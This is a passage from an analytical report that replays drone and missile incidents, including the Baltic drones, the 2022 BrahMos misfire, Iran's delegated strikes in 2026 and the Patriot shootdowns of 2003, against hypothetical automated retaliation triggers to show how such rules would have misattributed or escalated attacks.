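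Later that day the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, Margo Palloson, confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian. But in October 2026 prosecutors closed the case because the explosion had left too little of the drone to determine its origin reliably. They had consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a forensic examination, but neither established where it came from, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. A Ukrainian drone is still by far the most likely explanation, given the attack on Ust-Luga that night. Ukraine's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that the Baltic drones were its own (24 Kanal's *Упавшие в странах Балтии дроны могли быть украинскими* (2026)).

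Officials and analysts mostly suspect that Russian jamming and false satellite-navigation signals are diverting the drones. Nobody has established whether Russia steers them towards NATO countries or merely pushes them off course while protecting its ports.

The table applies the same hypothetical system to Latvia and Estonia, without the condition about buildings. It assumes that the system treats the country a drone arrives from as the launch place, because radar did not detect the drone earlier, and that the report trigger accepts only statements by Baltic officials that name a state as the drone's owner.

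| Trigger | Krāslava, Latvia | Auvere, Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-point | Strikes Russia at about 02:30 | Strikes Russia at about 03:45 |
| Report | Strikes Ukraine that morning | Strikes Ukraine later that day |
| Weapon-type | Strikes Ukraine once analysts identify the debris | Does not fire, for lack of identifiable debris |
| Agreement | Does not fire, because track and debris disagree | Does not fire, because track and official finding disagree |

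The launch-point trigger would have set off an attack on Russia, a nuclear power, over drones that Ukraine had launched at Russia, at least in Latvia's case. If the report trigger had also used Spanish press reports, it could have set off a strike on Russia over Auvere as well. Using only official statements, it would have set off a strike on Ukraine over a finding that Estonian prosecutors later could not support.

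The agreement trigger does well here, although partly by luck. If a wider radar network had followed the drone from take-off to Krāslava, both of the trigger's indicators would have pointed to Ukraine and the trigger would have fired, as it could have done after Przewodów. An enemy could also create a false match. In October 2026 Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, warned that Russia held many captured Ukrainian drones and could use them for provocations on Polish territory, according to Fakti's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards*.

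The incidents continued on 1 September 2026, when one drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva and turned back before the border, and about half an hour later another entered the south-east of the country. Turkish jets took off but did not fire (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On 11 November at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). The public alerts that night warned of unidentified drones from Russia or Belarus (Reuters, 2026, *Baltic nations briefly issue drone alerts as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). The alerts were right about where the drones came from, but an automated system using them to decide which country to blame would have wrongly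 chosen Russia or Belarus.

### A Russian missile in Lublin province

The first account is sometimes right. Air-raid sirens sounded in Lublin at about 03:50 on 30 July 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, and searchers later found a crater some 95 kilometres inside Poland. Tusk said the same day that a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile had crossed the border. Prosecutors confirmed this from fragments on 31 July, with help from a Ukrainian expert who had arrived the evening before. They also determined that the missile was made in the Moscow region in the second quarter of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Russian missile that hit Poland was made only months earlier* (2026).

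This case was easier than the others because Russia both designs and fires the Kh-101. The weapon-type trigger would have correctly identified Russia, as would the report trigger. But Russian bombers release these missiles far from their targets, and this one crossed Ukraine to reach Poland. A launch-point trigger with data on only the last part of the flight would have attributed the Russian missile to Ukraine, just as it attributed a Ukrainian drone in Latvia to Russia. The agreement trigger could not have fired without a track back to the bomber. Nobody has publicly established whether Russia meant the missile to land in Poland.

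Even when the attacker is known, the first identification of a weapon can be slightly wrong. After three Kh-101s came down in Poland on 20 November 2026, Kosiniak-Kamysz said that one of them was probably a jet-powered drone. Prosecutors corrected him two days later, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Trzeci obiekt też był rosyjskim pociskiem. Oficjalne ustalenia śledczych* (2026). A counter-strike would still have had the same target, because Tusk had said on the first day that everything that fell had come from Russia.

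He also called it an intentional provocation, because the missiles had landed near an allied military exercise (TVN24's *Prokuratura poinformowała, jakie rakiety spadły we wschodniej Polsce*). President Trump told Fox News that Russia had not meant to do it (the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *В Полша са се взривили три руски ракети*, 2026).

Swedish Gripen pilots had tried to intercept the missiles, which were over Poland for about three minutes. The pilots had permission to shoot but held fire because the weather was bad and they could not tell exactly what they were chasing, according to Radio ESKA's *Rosyjskie rakiety spadły w Polsce. Śledczy wznowili oględziny w Mołodyczu* (2026) and Sega.

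## The BrahMos missile that India fired into Pakistan by accident, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian missile crashed near Mian Channu, a town in Pakistan's Punjab province. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought three wars. Pakistan's military correctly named India as the source, but Pakistan still had to judge whether the strike was intentional. Two days after the crash, India admitted that it had fired the missile by mistake. Intent was also the question when three Kh-101 cruise missiles landed in Poland in November 2026. Tusk and Trump both knew the missiles were Russian, but they disagreed about whether Russia had meant them to land there.

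The BrahMos launch is the clearest test of a launch-point trigger, a rule that retaliates against the country a missile came from. A radar track led to a hostile state that had launched the missile, but by accident. At Abqaiq and Akrotiri, such a rule would have had no public track to use, and at Przewodów it would have identified a friendly country.

### Seven minutes of flight

Major General Babar Iftikhar, the Pakistani military's spokesman, and Air Vice Marshal Tariq Zia described the flight at a news conference on 10 March, which Dawn reported in *Indian missile flew over 100km inside Pakistan* (2022). At 18:43 Pakistani time (19:13 in India), the air force's operations centre picked up an object 104 kilometres inside India, flying at 40,000 feet and more than two and a half times the speed of sound. It headed south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres, then turned right and flew north-west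 over the border. At 18:50 it faded from radar near Mian Channu. It had covered 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, an average of about 2,000 kilometres an hour, so it had probably slowed as it descended.

At the speed Zia gave, the missile flew over India for about a minute and a half before it turned. Pakistan believed it had been heading for the Mahajan firing range in Rajasthan, according to The War Zone's *India Admits It Accidentally Fired A Cruise Missile Into Pakistan*. The turn was the first sign that it was coming towards Pakistan, and it crashed roughly five minutes later.

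The missile's altitude made it much easier to track than the drones in the earlier cases. By the earlier formula, a radar with its antenna at 30 metres can detect a target at 40,000 feet from about 480 kilometres away.

Some people doubted that Pakistan had tracked the missile live. Christopher Clary, a South Asia specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, said it was "by no means clear" that Pakistani radars had observed the missile. An Indian author argued that a military that had tracked it would not have waited a day to mention it. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani research institute, replied that Zia had displayed the track at the news conference. If the display was genuine, a radar recorded the flight, but that does not prove anyone understood the recording while the missile was in the air.

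The exact launch site is also unsettled. Pakistan placed the origin near the town of Sirsa, while unnamed people in India told Bloomberg that the missile had left from Ambala, some 190 kilometres to the north-east. Both places are well inside India. The War Zone noted that no ground-launched missiles of this type were known to be based near Sirsa. But the missiles travel on trucks, so a unit can launch them away from its base.

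### Two days without a public explanation

The first local reports suggested that a training aircraft or a drone had crashed into a cold-storage building. Iftikhar was the first official to give an assessment, about 24 hours after the crash. He blamed India for the launch but did not call it deliberate, and he left India to explain the cause, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Of the first assessments examined so far, his holds up best, partly because he claimed no more than he knew.

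India's defence ministry responded on Friday 11 March, after Pakistan had summoned India's envoy. The ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Firstpost's *Technical malfunction during maintenance led to accidental firing of missile* (2022) is time-stamped 21:30 Indian time, so India admitted the launch within about 50 hours.

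India soon stopped attributing the launch to a technical malfunction. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh did not mention one when he spoke to parliament on 15 March, The Wire noted. In August the air force dismissed three officers, saying they had caused the launch by departing from standard procedure (DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022)).

The cause of the launch became public only in March 2024, when the air force replied to a lawsuit by one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, 2024). According to the reply, as reported by The Economic Times, a convoy was preparing to move as part of an inspection, and the crew failed to first disconnect the "combat connectors" that join each missile to the launch vehicle's junction box. Sharma alleged that an air commodore and a squadron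 leader had then ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon, which the air force denied. His case was still pending in April 2025, when the Delhi High Court (2025) set another date for September.

Almost all the evidence that this was an accident comes from India. Pakistan rejected India's internal inquiry, demanded a joint one, and asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile, according to a report on ttef.in. A rogue crew would change the conclusions about both who was responsible and whether the launch was intentional. But no public evidence suggests there was one, and the official account is humiliating enough for India to be credible. Sharma, who has strong reason to attack that account, disputes who was to blame but still calls the launch an accident in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

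### The report that Pakistan nearly fired back

On 15 March 2022, Bloomberg reported in *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because "an initial assessment indicated something was amiss".

Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". It said its sources for the launch were in India, but did not say which country its sources for the counter-strike came from, or whether any of them had been involved in the decision. Neither government confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The Indian air force, army and defence ministry did not respond to its questions, and Pakistan's army and foreign ministry did not immediately respond.

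Other evidence is consistent with the report but adds little support. Iftikhar had said that the air force began "required tactical actions" as the missile flew, a phrase that could cover anything from alerting an air-defence battery to preparing an attack. Gluck observes in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* that Pakistan did not appear to threaten retaliation in public. If the sources were Pakistani, they stood to gain from the story, because it made India look reckless and their own forces look ready and restrained.

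The report does not explain what seemed wrong or how close anyone came to giving an order. Its account is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is true, people who had correctly identified the attacker stopped a strike because they had doubts about the attack itself. None of the model triggers includes a step where such doubts could arise.

### Four triggers, one answer

Suppose Pakistan had been using the hypothetical system from the earlier cases, with conventional missiles that could reach India and no human check. If the radar track had been available live and the system had counted a damaged wall as an attack, all four triggers could have set off a strike on India.

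| Trigger | Input | When it fires (Pakistani time) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-point | Radar track back into India | 9 March, 18:46 if crossing the border counts as an attack; 18:50 if only an impact does |
| Report | Iftikhar's news conference | Evening of 10 March |
| Weapon-type | Identification of the missile as a BrahMos | By 11 March |
| Agreement | Radar track and wreckage | 10 March, 18:50, if analysts had identified the wreckage by then |

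The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India developed jointly with Russia. A weapon-type trigger based on who designed the missile would therefore return both India and Russia, while one based on known arsenals would point to India. An unnamed Pakistani official had called the missile a BrahMos by 11 March, according to DW, although India's statement that day did not specify the type.

A cautious programmer might set the report trigger to ignore accusations and wait until the attacker claimed responsibility. It would still have launched a missile in retaliation, because India acknowledged responsibility on 11 March in a statement of regret.

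The agreement trigger might not have fired at its 24-hour check, because Zia said at the news conference that the military was still examining the remains, as TRT World's *India's 'supersonic missile' damages wall in Pakistan's Punjab* reports. But a longer wait would only have strengthened the case for firing. The wreckage would have matched India's arsenal, and India's admission would then have been an independent indicator, better than any debris. More time also made a strike on the launching country more likely after Przewodów. Waiting helps this kind of rule when the launcher is misidentified at first, which did not happen here.

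Pakistan's programmer could not have escaped the problem by excluding friendly countries. India is the country such a system would exist to deter.

The launch-point trigger would have done the most damage because it would have acted first. Singh told parliament that India "later learnt" where its missile had landed, according to NDTV. If Indian commanders did not yet know, a Pakistani missile arriving that evening would have looked like an unprovoked attack. An Indian system with the same rule would have correctly traced it to Pakistan and fired back. The two systems could have started a war this way without either misidentifying where a missile came from or who fired it. Pakistan's missile might also have missed the unit responsible, since it would have struck near Sirsa, where the track began, and the launcher may have been at Ambala.

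### What could have shown it was an accident

A phone call from India could have explained the launch within minutes. The two armies have a hotline between their senior commanders, but Bloomberg's sources said that India did not use it and that air force officials were busy shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches. Other unnamed Indian sources told ThePrint that India had informed Pakistan long before the news conference. The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* could not confirm a claim that the notice went through the military operations channel. Pakistani officials complained of more than 24 hours of silence. Depending on the source, the explanation took between a few hours and two days to arrive, by which time three of the four triggers could have fired.

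India and Pakistan had agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. After the Przewodów strike, Milley's call to Moscow went unanswered. After the BrahMos launch, India would first have had to call Pakistan, and Pakistan would then have had to believe that the launch was a mistake, though a government that had attacked on purpose could have made the same claim.

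The second clue was that only one missile came. Pakistani radar operators could have known this within minutes, when no others followed. A country opening a war would be unlikely to send a single missile to a town that, according to Iftikhar, had no sensitive military site nearby. But the accident might have launched more than one. In its court reply, the air force faults the convoy commander for failing to make sure that "all missiles loaded" on the vehicle were disconnected, and Sharma says that the crew demonstrated a mission with three missiles that day. If several had flown, the launch would have been no more deliberate, but the incident would have lacked its most reassuring feature.

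The missile also failed to explode. People at the crash site could have known this at once, and the military announced about a day later that the missile was unarmed. An automated retaliation system would have needed someone to report that the missile had not exploded, and one set to fire when the missile crossed the border would have fired almost four minutes before the crash.

The reason the missile did not explode is still disputed. ThePrint's sources described a practice missile, identical to an armed one but without a warhead. Bloomberg's sources said the missile had not armed itself because it never reached its intended destination. In court the air force called it a "combat missile", which fits the second explanation better. Either way, the lack of an explosion is weak evidence about intent, because missiles fired deliberately can also fail to explode. Reports that a warhead did not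 explode can also be wrong, as early accounts were at Wyryki-Wola.

A program might also have treated the missile's sudden turn away from an Indian firing range as an attempt to hide the target, since cruise missiles are built to change course. A person could have seen the turn as a sign that something had gone wrong.

The political setting also hinted that the launch was not a deliberate attack. BusinessLIVE's *India says missile fired into Pakistan was an accident* (2022) reports that tensions had eased in recent months, so an Indian attack that Wednesday would have been unexpected. This evidence was available before the launch, but it is hard to write into a rule, and an attacker who wanted surprise would choose such a moment.

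### The same missile, fired on purpose

During a short conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a BrahMos at Nur Khan airbase, near Rawalpindi. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to OHeraldo's *Moment of Crisis*. A launch-point trigger would have detected the same thing as in 2022, a fast cruise missile launched from India. It would have been right to treat the 2025 missile as an attack, because India fired it deliberately, but it could not have distinguished that launch from the accidental one.

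During that conflict, rumours spread that India had attacked the Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal denied at the time that anything had hit it. In August 2026, 15 months after the strike, General Anil Chauhan, the former head of India's armed forces, said that an Indian loitering munition had hit the hills by accident (Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026)). India had sent it to find radars around Sargodha, about ten kilometres away. Such munitions circle while they look for a target, and Chauhan thought this one had come down on the hills after finding none. His account of the cause was an inference, and he belonged to the side that had fired the munition.

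## Iran in March 2026: retaliation under orders given in advance

If Bloomberg's sources were right, Pakistan held its fire after the BrahMos crash because someone looked at the evidence and had doubts. In Iran in March 2026, officers well down the ranks already had permission to fire, and American and Israeli strikes had killed many of the people who could have overruled them. Iran fired missiles and drones at six Arab states that month, including Oman, which had been trying to broker a deal between Iran and the United States.

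People carried out these strikes under standing instructions, so this was pre-delegated retaliation. No public evidence suggests that software released any of the weapons.

### Thirty-one commands

The Revolutionary Guard, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles and much of its stock of attack drones, announced a doctrine called "mosaic defence" in 2005. Its planners had studied American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where strikes on the leadership of highly centralised governments quickly turned the war against them, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026). The Guard reorganised itself into 31 commands, one for each province. Each has its own headquarters and chain of command so that it can keep fighting without Tehran, as RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* explains.

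Iranian officials have confirmed parts of this. Reza Talaeinik, a deputy defence minister, said on television on 3 March that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that units were following instructions they had received in advance. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026), drawing on six Iranian and regional sources, reported that the Guard had delegated authority far down the ranks before the war, and that mid-ranking officers had the power to attack neighbouring states.

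Outsiders have inferred the rest. Experts told RFE/RL that decentralised units were more likely to make navigation errors or fire without coordination, which could explain hits on hotels and shopping malls. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guard for an American group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme, saw the attacks on civilian targets as a possible sign that command was breaking down. Reuters cautioned that the attacks might also reflect a deliberate strategy.

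Aarabi and Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, both describe a scheme for defending a province under attack, which is a very different task from firing at a port in another country. Nobody has published the instructions, which would show who could order such a strike and against which targets.

The Guard's officers had launch authority before the bombing began, whereas the duty crew in Perimeter's bunker would receive it only after a nuclear attack.

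### Duqm

The opening strikes on 28 February killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and Mohammad Pakpour, the head of the Guard. Iran began firing at the United Arab Emirates almost at once, and at Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. The next day two drones attacked Duqm, a commercial port in Oman. One hit a building that housed foreign workers and injured one of them, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Weeks earlier, Oman's foreign minister had been mediating indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva.

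Araghchi disowned the attack that day. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he told Al Jazeera, in an interview quoted in Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). He described the military units as "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were acting on "general instructions". He also said the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If that warning went out after the war began, the units were less isolated than he suggested. The same day, he boasted on X that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" let Iran decide when and how the war would end.

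Drones attacked Duqm again on 3 March and hit a fuel tank, according to Iran International's *Fuel tank hit at Oman’s Duqm port in drone attack* (2026). On 11 March a drone set fire to petrol tanks at Salalah, another Omani port. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 11, 2026* (2026) judged that Iran had probably aimed at the same tanks on 3 March.

A mistake by an isolated crew could more easily explain one strike than three or four attacks on two ports in eleven days. An instruction to hit any port that American forces may use would explain the attacks better, because Oman agreed in 2019 to let US forces use both Duqm and Salalah. Under such an instruction, Oman could have become a target without anyone in Tehran deciding to attack it. This is only a guess, since the instructions are secret.

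### The president's apology

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours in a video address for strikes on their territory. Iran International's *Pezeshkian grilled after apologizing for ‘fire at will’ strikes on neighbors* (2026) quotes him as saying that the armed forces had so far acted with "a kind of 'fire at will' authority". The interim council running the country had decided the day before that the armed forces must stop striking neighbours unless an attack on Iran came from a neighbour's territory.

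Other Iranian politicians rejected both the apology and the description. Ezzatollah Zarghami, a former culture minister, wrote that the forces had not been firing at will. Jalal Rashidi Koochi, a former member of parliament, wrote, "We made no mistake." The apology also angered the Guard, and Pezeshkian had to retract part of it, according to Reuters' *With top figures dead, who is now running Iran?* (2026).

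The attacks continued. Explosions hit Dubai's airport on the day he spoke, and on 11 March the United Arab Emirates intercepted 39 drones. It seems more likely that the Guard's leaders did not want to enforce the new order than that some units never received it. By 4 March their new chief, Ahmad Vahidi, was attending every high-level meeting, so he almost certainly knew the government's policy. Later that month unnamed sources told Iran International (2026), a London-based channel hostile to Iran's government, that Pezeshkian and Vahidi seriously disagreed and that the president had criticised the continuing attacks on neighbours.

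### Was delegation an excuse?

*Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (Mardo Soghom, Middle East Forum, 2026) argues that Iran planned the Gulf strikes. Soghom notes that Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the Emirates on the first day, and reasons that disorganised units acting alone would have managed only sporadic launches.

Iranian statements support him. In October 2024 a senior Iranian official said that Iran had warned the Gulf states against letting anyone use their airspace or bases against it (Free Malaysia Today, *Gulf states must not let airspace be used against Iran*, 2024). Araghchi said in March that Iran had planned its response beforehand. He later told Al Jazeera that wherever American forces gathered, "they were targeted", even if some of those places were near cities (Dawn, 2026).

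But a planned strike can also be a delegated one. Detailed advance instructions could produce a salvo of 346 weapons without anyone in Tehran ordering it that morning. Soghom's argument is therefore strong against Pezeshkian's claim that leaderless forces had acted "on their own initiative", but much weaker against Araghchi's claim that they were following instructions. If Araghchi was right, the people who wrote the instructions were still responsible for the strikes.

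The excuse is more plausible in Oman's case, because attacking a mediator brought Iran no obvious benefit. But Araghchi had a motive to offer it, since the Gulf states were furious, and nobody outside Iran could check his claim about isolated units.

### A missile near Turkey and drones in Nakhchivan

On 4 March NATO air defences destroyed a ballistic missile that had flown from Iran over Iraq and Syria towards Turkey. An unnamed Turkish official said it had been "aimed at a base in Greek Cyprus but veered off course", according to AFP's *Turkey says missile launched from Iran destroyed by NATO* (2026). This was plausible, because a drone had hit Akrotiri in Cyprus two days earlier. But the next day NATO (2026) condemned "Iran’s targeting of Türkiye", as though the target were known. Iran's armed forces denied firing any missile towards Turkey (Arab News, *Iran’s armed forces deny firing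 missile toward Turkiye*, 2026).

If Turkey had used a system that automatically retaliated against a missile's launch point, it would have struck Iran regardless of the missile's target, bringing a NATO member into the war. Turkey instead summoned the Iranian ambassador. By 30 March, NATO had intercepted four missiles in or near Turkish airspace, according to Reuters' *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (2026). Four separate navigation failures are less likely than one, although a fault shared by all the missiles could have sent them off course.

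On 5 March a drone hit the airport terminal in Nakhchivan, an Azerbaijani exclave that borders Iran, and another fell near a school. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, accused Iran that day and ordered preparations to retaliate (Aga, *Azerbaijani president accuses Iran of drone strike on Nakhchivan, orders retaliatory preparations*, 2026). His government cited technical evidence that four drones had come from Iranian territory. Iran's General Staff denied launching any and suggested that Israel might be responsible (Xinhua, *Iran denies drone strikes on Azerbaijan, suggests Israel may be responsible*, 2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists four people injured and in July still called the attack an "alleged" Iranian strike.

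Mammadov (2026), in *Iranian president admits responsibility for attacks on Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan*, treated Pezeshkian's apology of 7 March as a confession. But Pezeshkian had apologised to neighbouring countries in general, and on 8 March he told Aliyev by phone that Iran had not been involved. Azerbaijan reopened its border to Iranian cargo on 9 March and sent 30 tonnes of aid on 10 March, according to Wikipedia's *2026 alleged Iranian strikes on Azerbaijan*. An automated system using either Aliyev's statement or Azerbaijan's launch data would have struck Iran on 5 March.

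Delegation makes such denials harder to interpret. If local commanders can fire on their own authority, the General Staff may in good faith deny a launch that nobody has reported to it.

### Sparing neighbours on one condition

Pezeshkian's condition amounts to a launch-point trigger operated by people. If an American crew launched a missile from Emirati soil, Iran would treat the Emirates as a target. On 21 March Iran's military command applied the same rule to two disputed Gulf islands, threatening "heavy strikes" on Ras Al Khaimah, one of the seven emirates, if any further attack on the islands came from Emirati territory (AFP's *Iran military warns UAE over attacks on disputed Gulf islands* (2026)).

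Not all Iranian officials used Pezeshkian's test. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said on 5 March that Iran could strike only states that hosted its enemies' bases, according to *Iran denies involvement in Nakhichevan drone incident* (2026). Iran already knew where those bases were, so his test, unlike Pezeshkian's, required no evidence about any particular attack.

A week after the apology, Araghchi accused the United States of attacking Kharg Island, the centre of Iran's oil exports, from neighbouring countries. He said American forces had fired from Ras Al Khaimah and from near Dubai using HIMARS, a truck-mounted missile launcher, but offered no evidence. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, called this geographically implausible. The paper put the range of HIMARS at 480 kilometres and Kharg's distance at roughly 600 kilometres from Ras Al Khaimah and 665 from Dubai.

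The launcher's range depends on which missile it carries. The distance from Ras Al Khaimah also seems too low, since the city and the island are about 675 kilometres apart by their coordinates. The ranges below come from TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles* (2026) and *America's New PrSM Ballistic Missile Just Made Its Combat Debut* (2026), and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *First use of the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) against Iran* (2026).

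| Missile | Published range | Could it reach Kharg from Dubai or Ras Al Khaimah? |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rockets, longest-range version | 150 km | No |
| ATACMS | about 300 km | No |
| Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), current version | at least 500 km | Not at the published minimum |
| PrSM, if it has met the US Army's range goal | about 650 km | No, it falls 15 to 25 km short |
| PrSM, future versions | over 1,000 km | Yes, but they are still in development |

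The National was therefore probably right, but its argument is not conclusive, because the PrSM's advertised range of "499+ km" is a minimum. TWZ thought the Army might already have reached its goal of 650 kilometres. For Araghchi's claim to be true, the missile would have to fly more than 650 kilometres.

American crews may have fired at Iran from elsewhere in the Gulf. Observers traced a video of two HIMARS launchers to a beach in Bahrain, and another image appeared to show an empty ATACMS container in Kuwait. The beach is about 330 kilometres from Kharg, within range of the PrSM, and Kuwait City is about 225 kilometres away, within range of both the PrSM and ATACMS. Araghchi could have been right that the attack came from a neighbour's territory but named the wrong neighbour. No public evidence establishes that HIMARS fired at Kharg.

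His accusation would still have been enough to permit a strike on the Emirates under the condition of 7 March. Iran both wanted to retaliate and judged where the attack had come from. Soghom had predicted that Iran could always claim hostile fire from a neighbour's territory when it wanted to attack.

The Emirates may have met the condition later. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that they had secretly attacked Iran themselves in early April, hitting a refinery on Lavan Island. Reuters could not verify this, according to Aaj News' *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026), and the Emirates neither confirmed nor denied it. investingLive's *UAE carried out covert strikes on Iran as Gulf war escalated* (2026) reports that Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at the Emirates and Kuwait. Even if the Journal's report is correct, an Emirati attack in April is not evidence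 that American missiles came from the Emirates in March, and it does not explain why Iran also struck Kuwait.

### People and machines with the same orders

The advance orders achieved their main purpose, because Iran kept retaliating after losing its supreme leader and many senior commanders. They may also have made the war harder to limit, although the dispute between the president and the Guard could explain much of that difficulty.

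It is difficult to draw conclusions about machines from this episode. The United States and Israel attacked openly, so Iran did not have to work out who had started the war. Its officers had to interpret general instructions to decide which other countries to hit. A programmer would have had to specify those countries in advance. A machine might have spared Duqm if Oman had been on a list of protected states, but if the rule had covered every port open to American forces, it would have attacked Duqm until someone changed the rule.

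A human crew can question or refuse an instruction. There are no public reports of an Iranian unit doing so in March 2026, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of a strike that a crew decided not to make.

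## Air defences and warning systems that misread early sensor data

The replays had to assume what a machine would do with early data. Air defence records show what crews and computers did with such data, often within a minute. These records are relevant because interception, like retaliation, starts with deciding what a sensor has detected and whether it is hostile.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

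The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. The Tornado's descent met the computer's criteria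 for anti-radiation missiles, which covered those from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

The battery also sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

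The crew had about a minute to decide. They were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, which cites the inquiry by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM concluded they had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules.

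The British board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have prevented an automated strike in this case because the first identification was wrong, whereas after Przewodów and the BrahMos launch it would have made one more likely.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before the system could fire. On 2 April, with this order in force, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. There are two accounts of how it happened.

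The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises CENTCOM's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. CENTCOM did not explain how the radars could have confused a jet with a much faster missile.

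Hawley explains that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and detected White's jet instead.

CENTCOM says people misidentified an aircraft and ordered the shot, while Hawley says a machine fired at a nonexistent missile after an officer unknowingly removed the last safeguard. The two accounts also have different implications for the agreement trigger. If the same interference affected both batteries, their reports were not independent, and the second report added no evidence.

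Even a very low error rate would have caused trouble in that war, because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,500 flights, but they made up 18 percent of the system's 11 engagements. The Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and recommended more operator control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused any damage or loss of life.

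In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook his own side's Patriot battery for an enemy one, fired on it and hit it. Nobody was hurt, according to the US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. Press reports at the time said that the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft. If so, the pilot responded as a launch-point trigger would.

### Iran Air 655: correct data, misread by the crew

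On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | What crew members recalled |
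|---|---|---|
| 15–16 nautical miles | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet in one account, 11,000 in another |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | Mostly between 6,000 and 8,000 feet |
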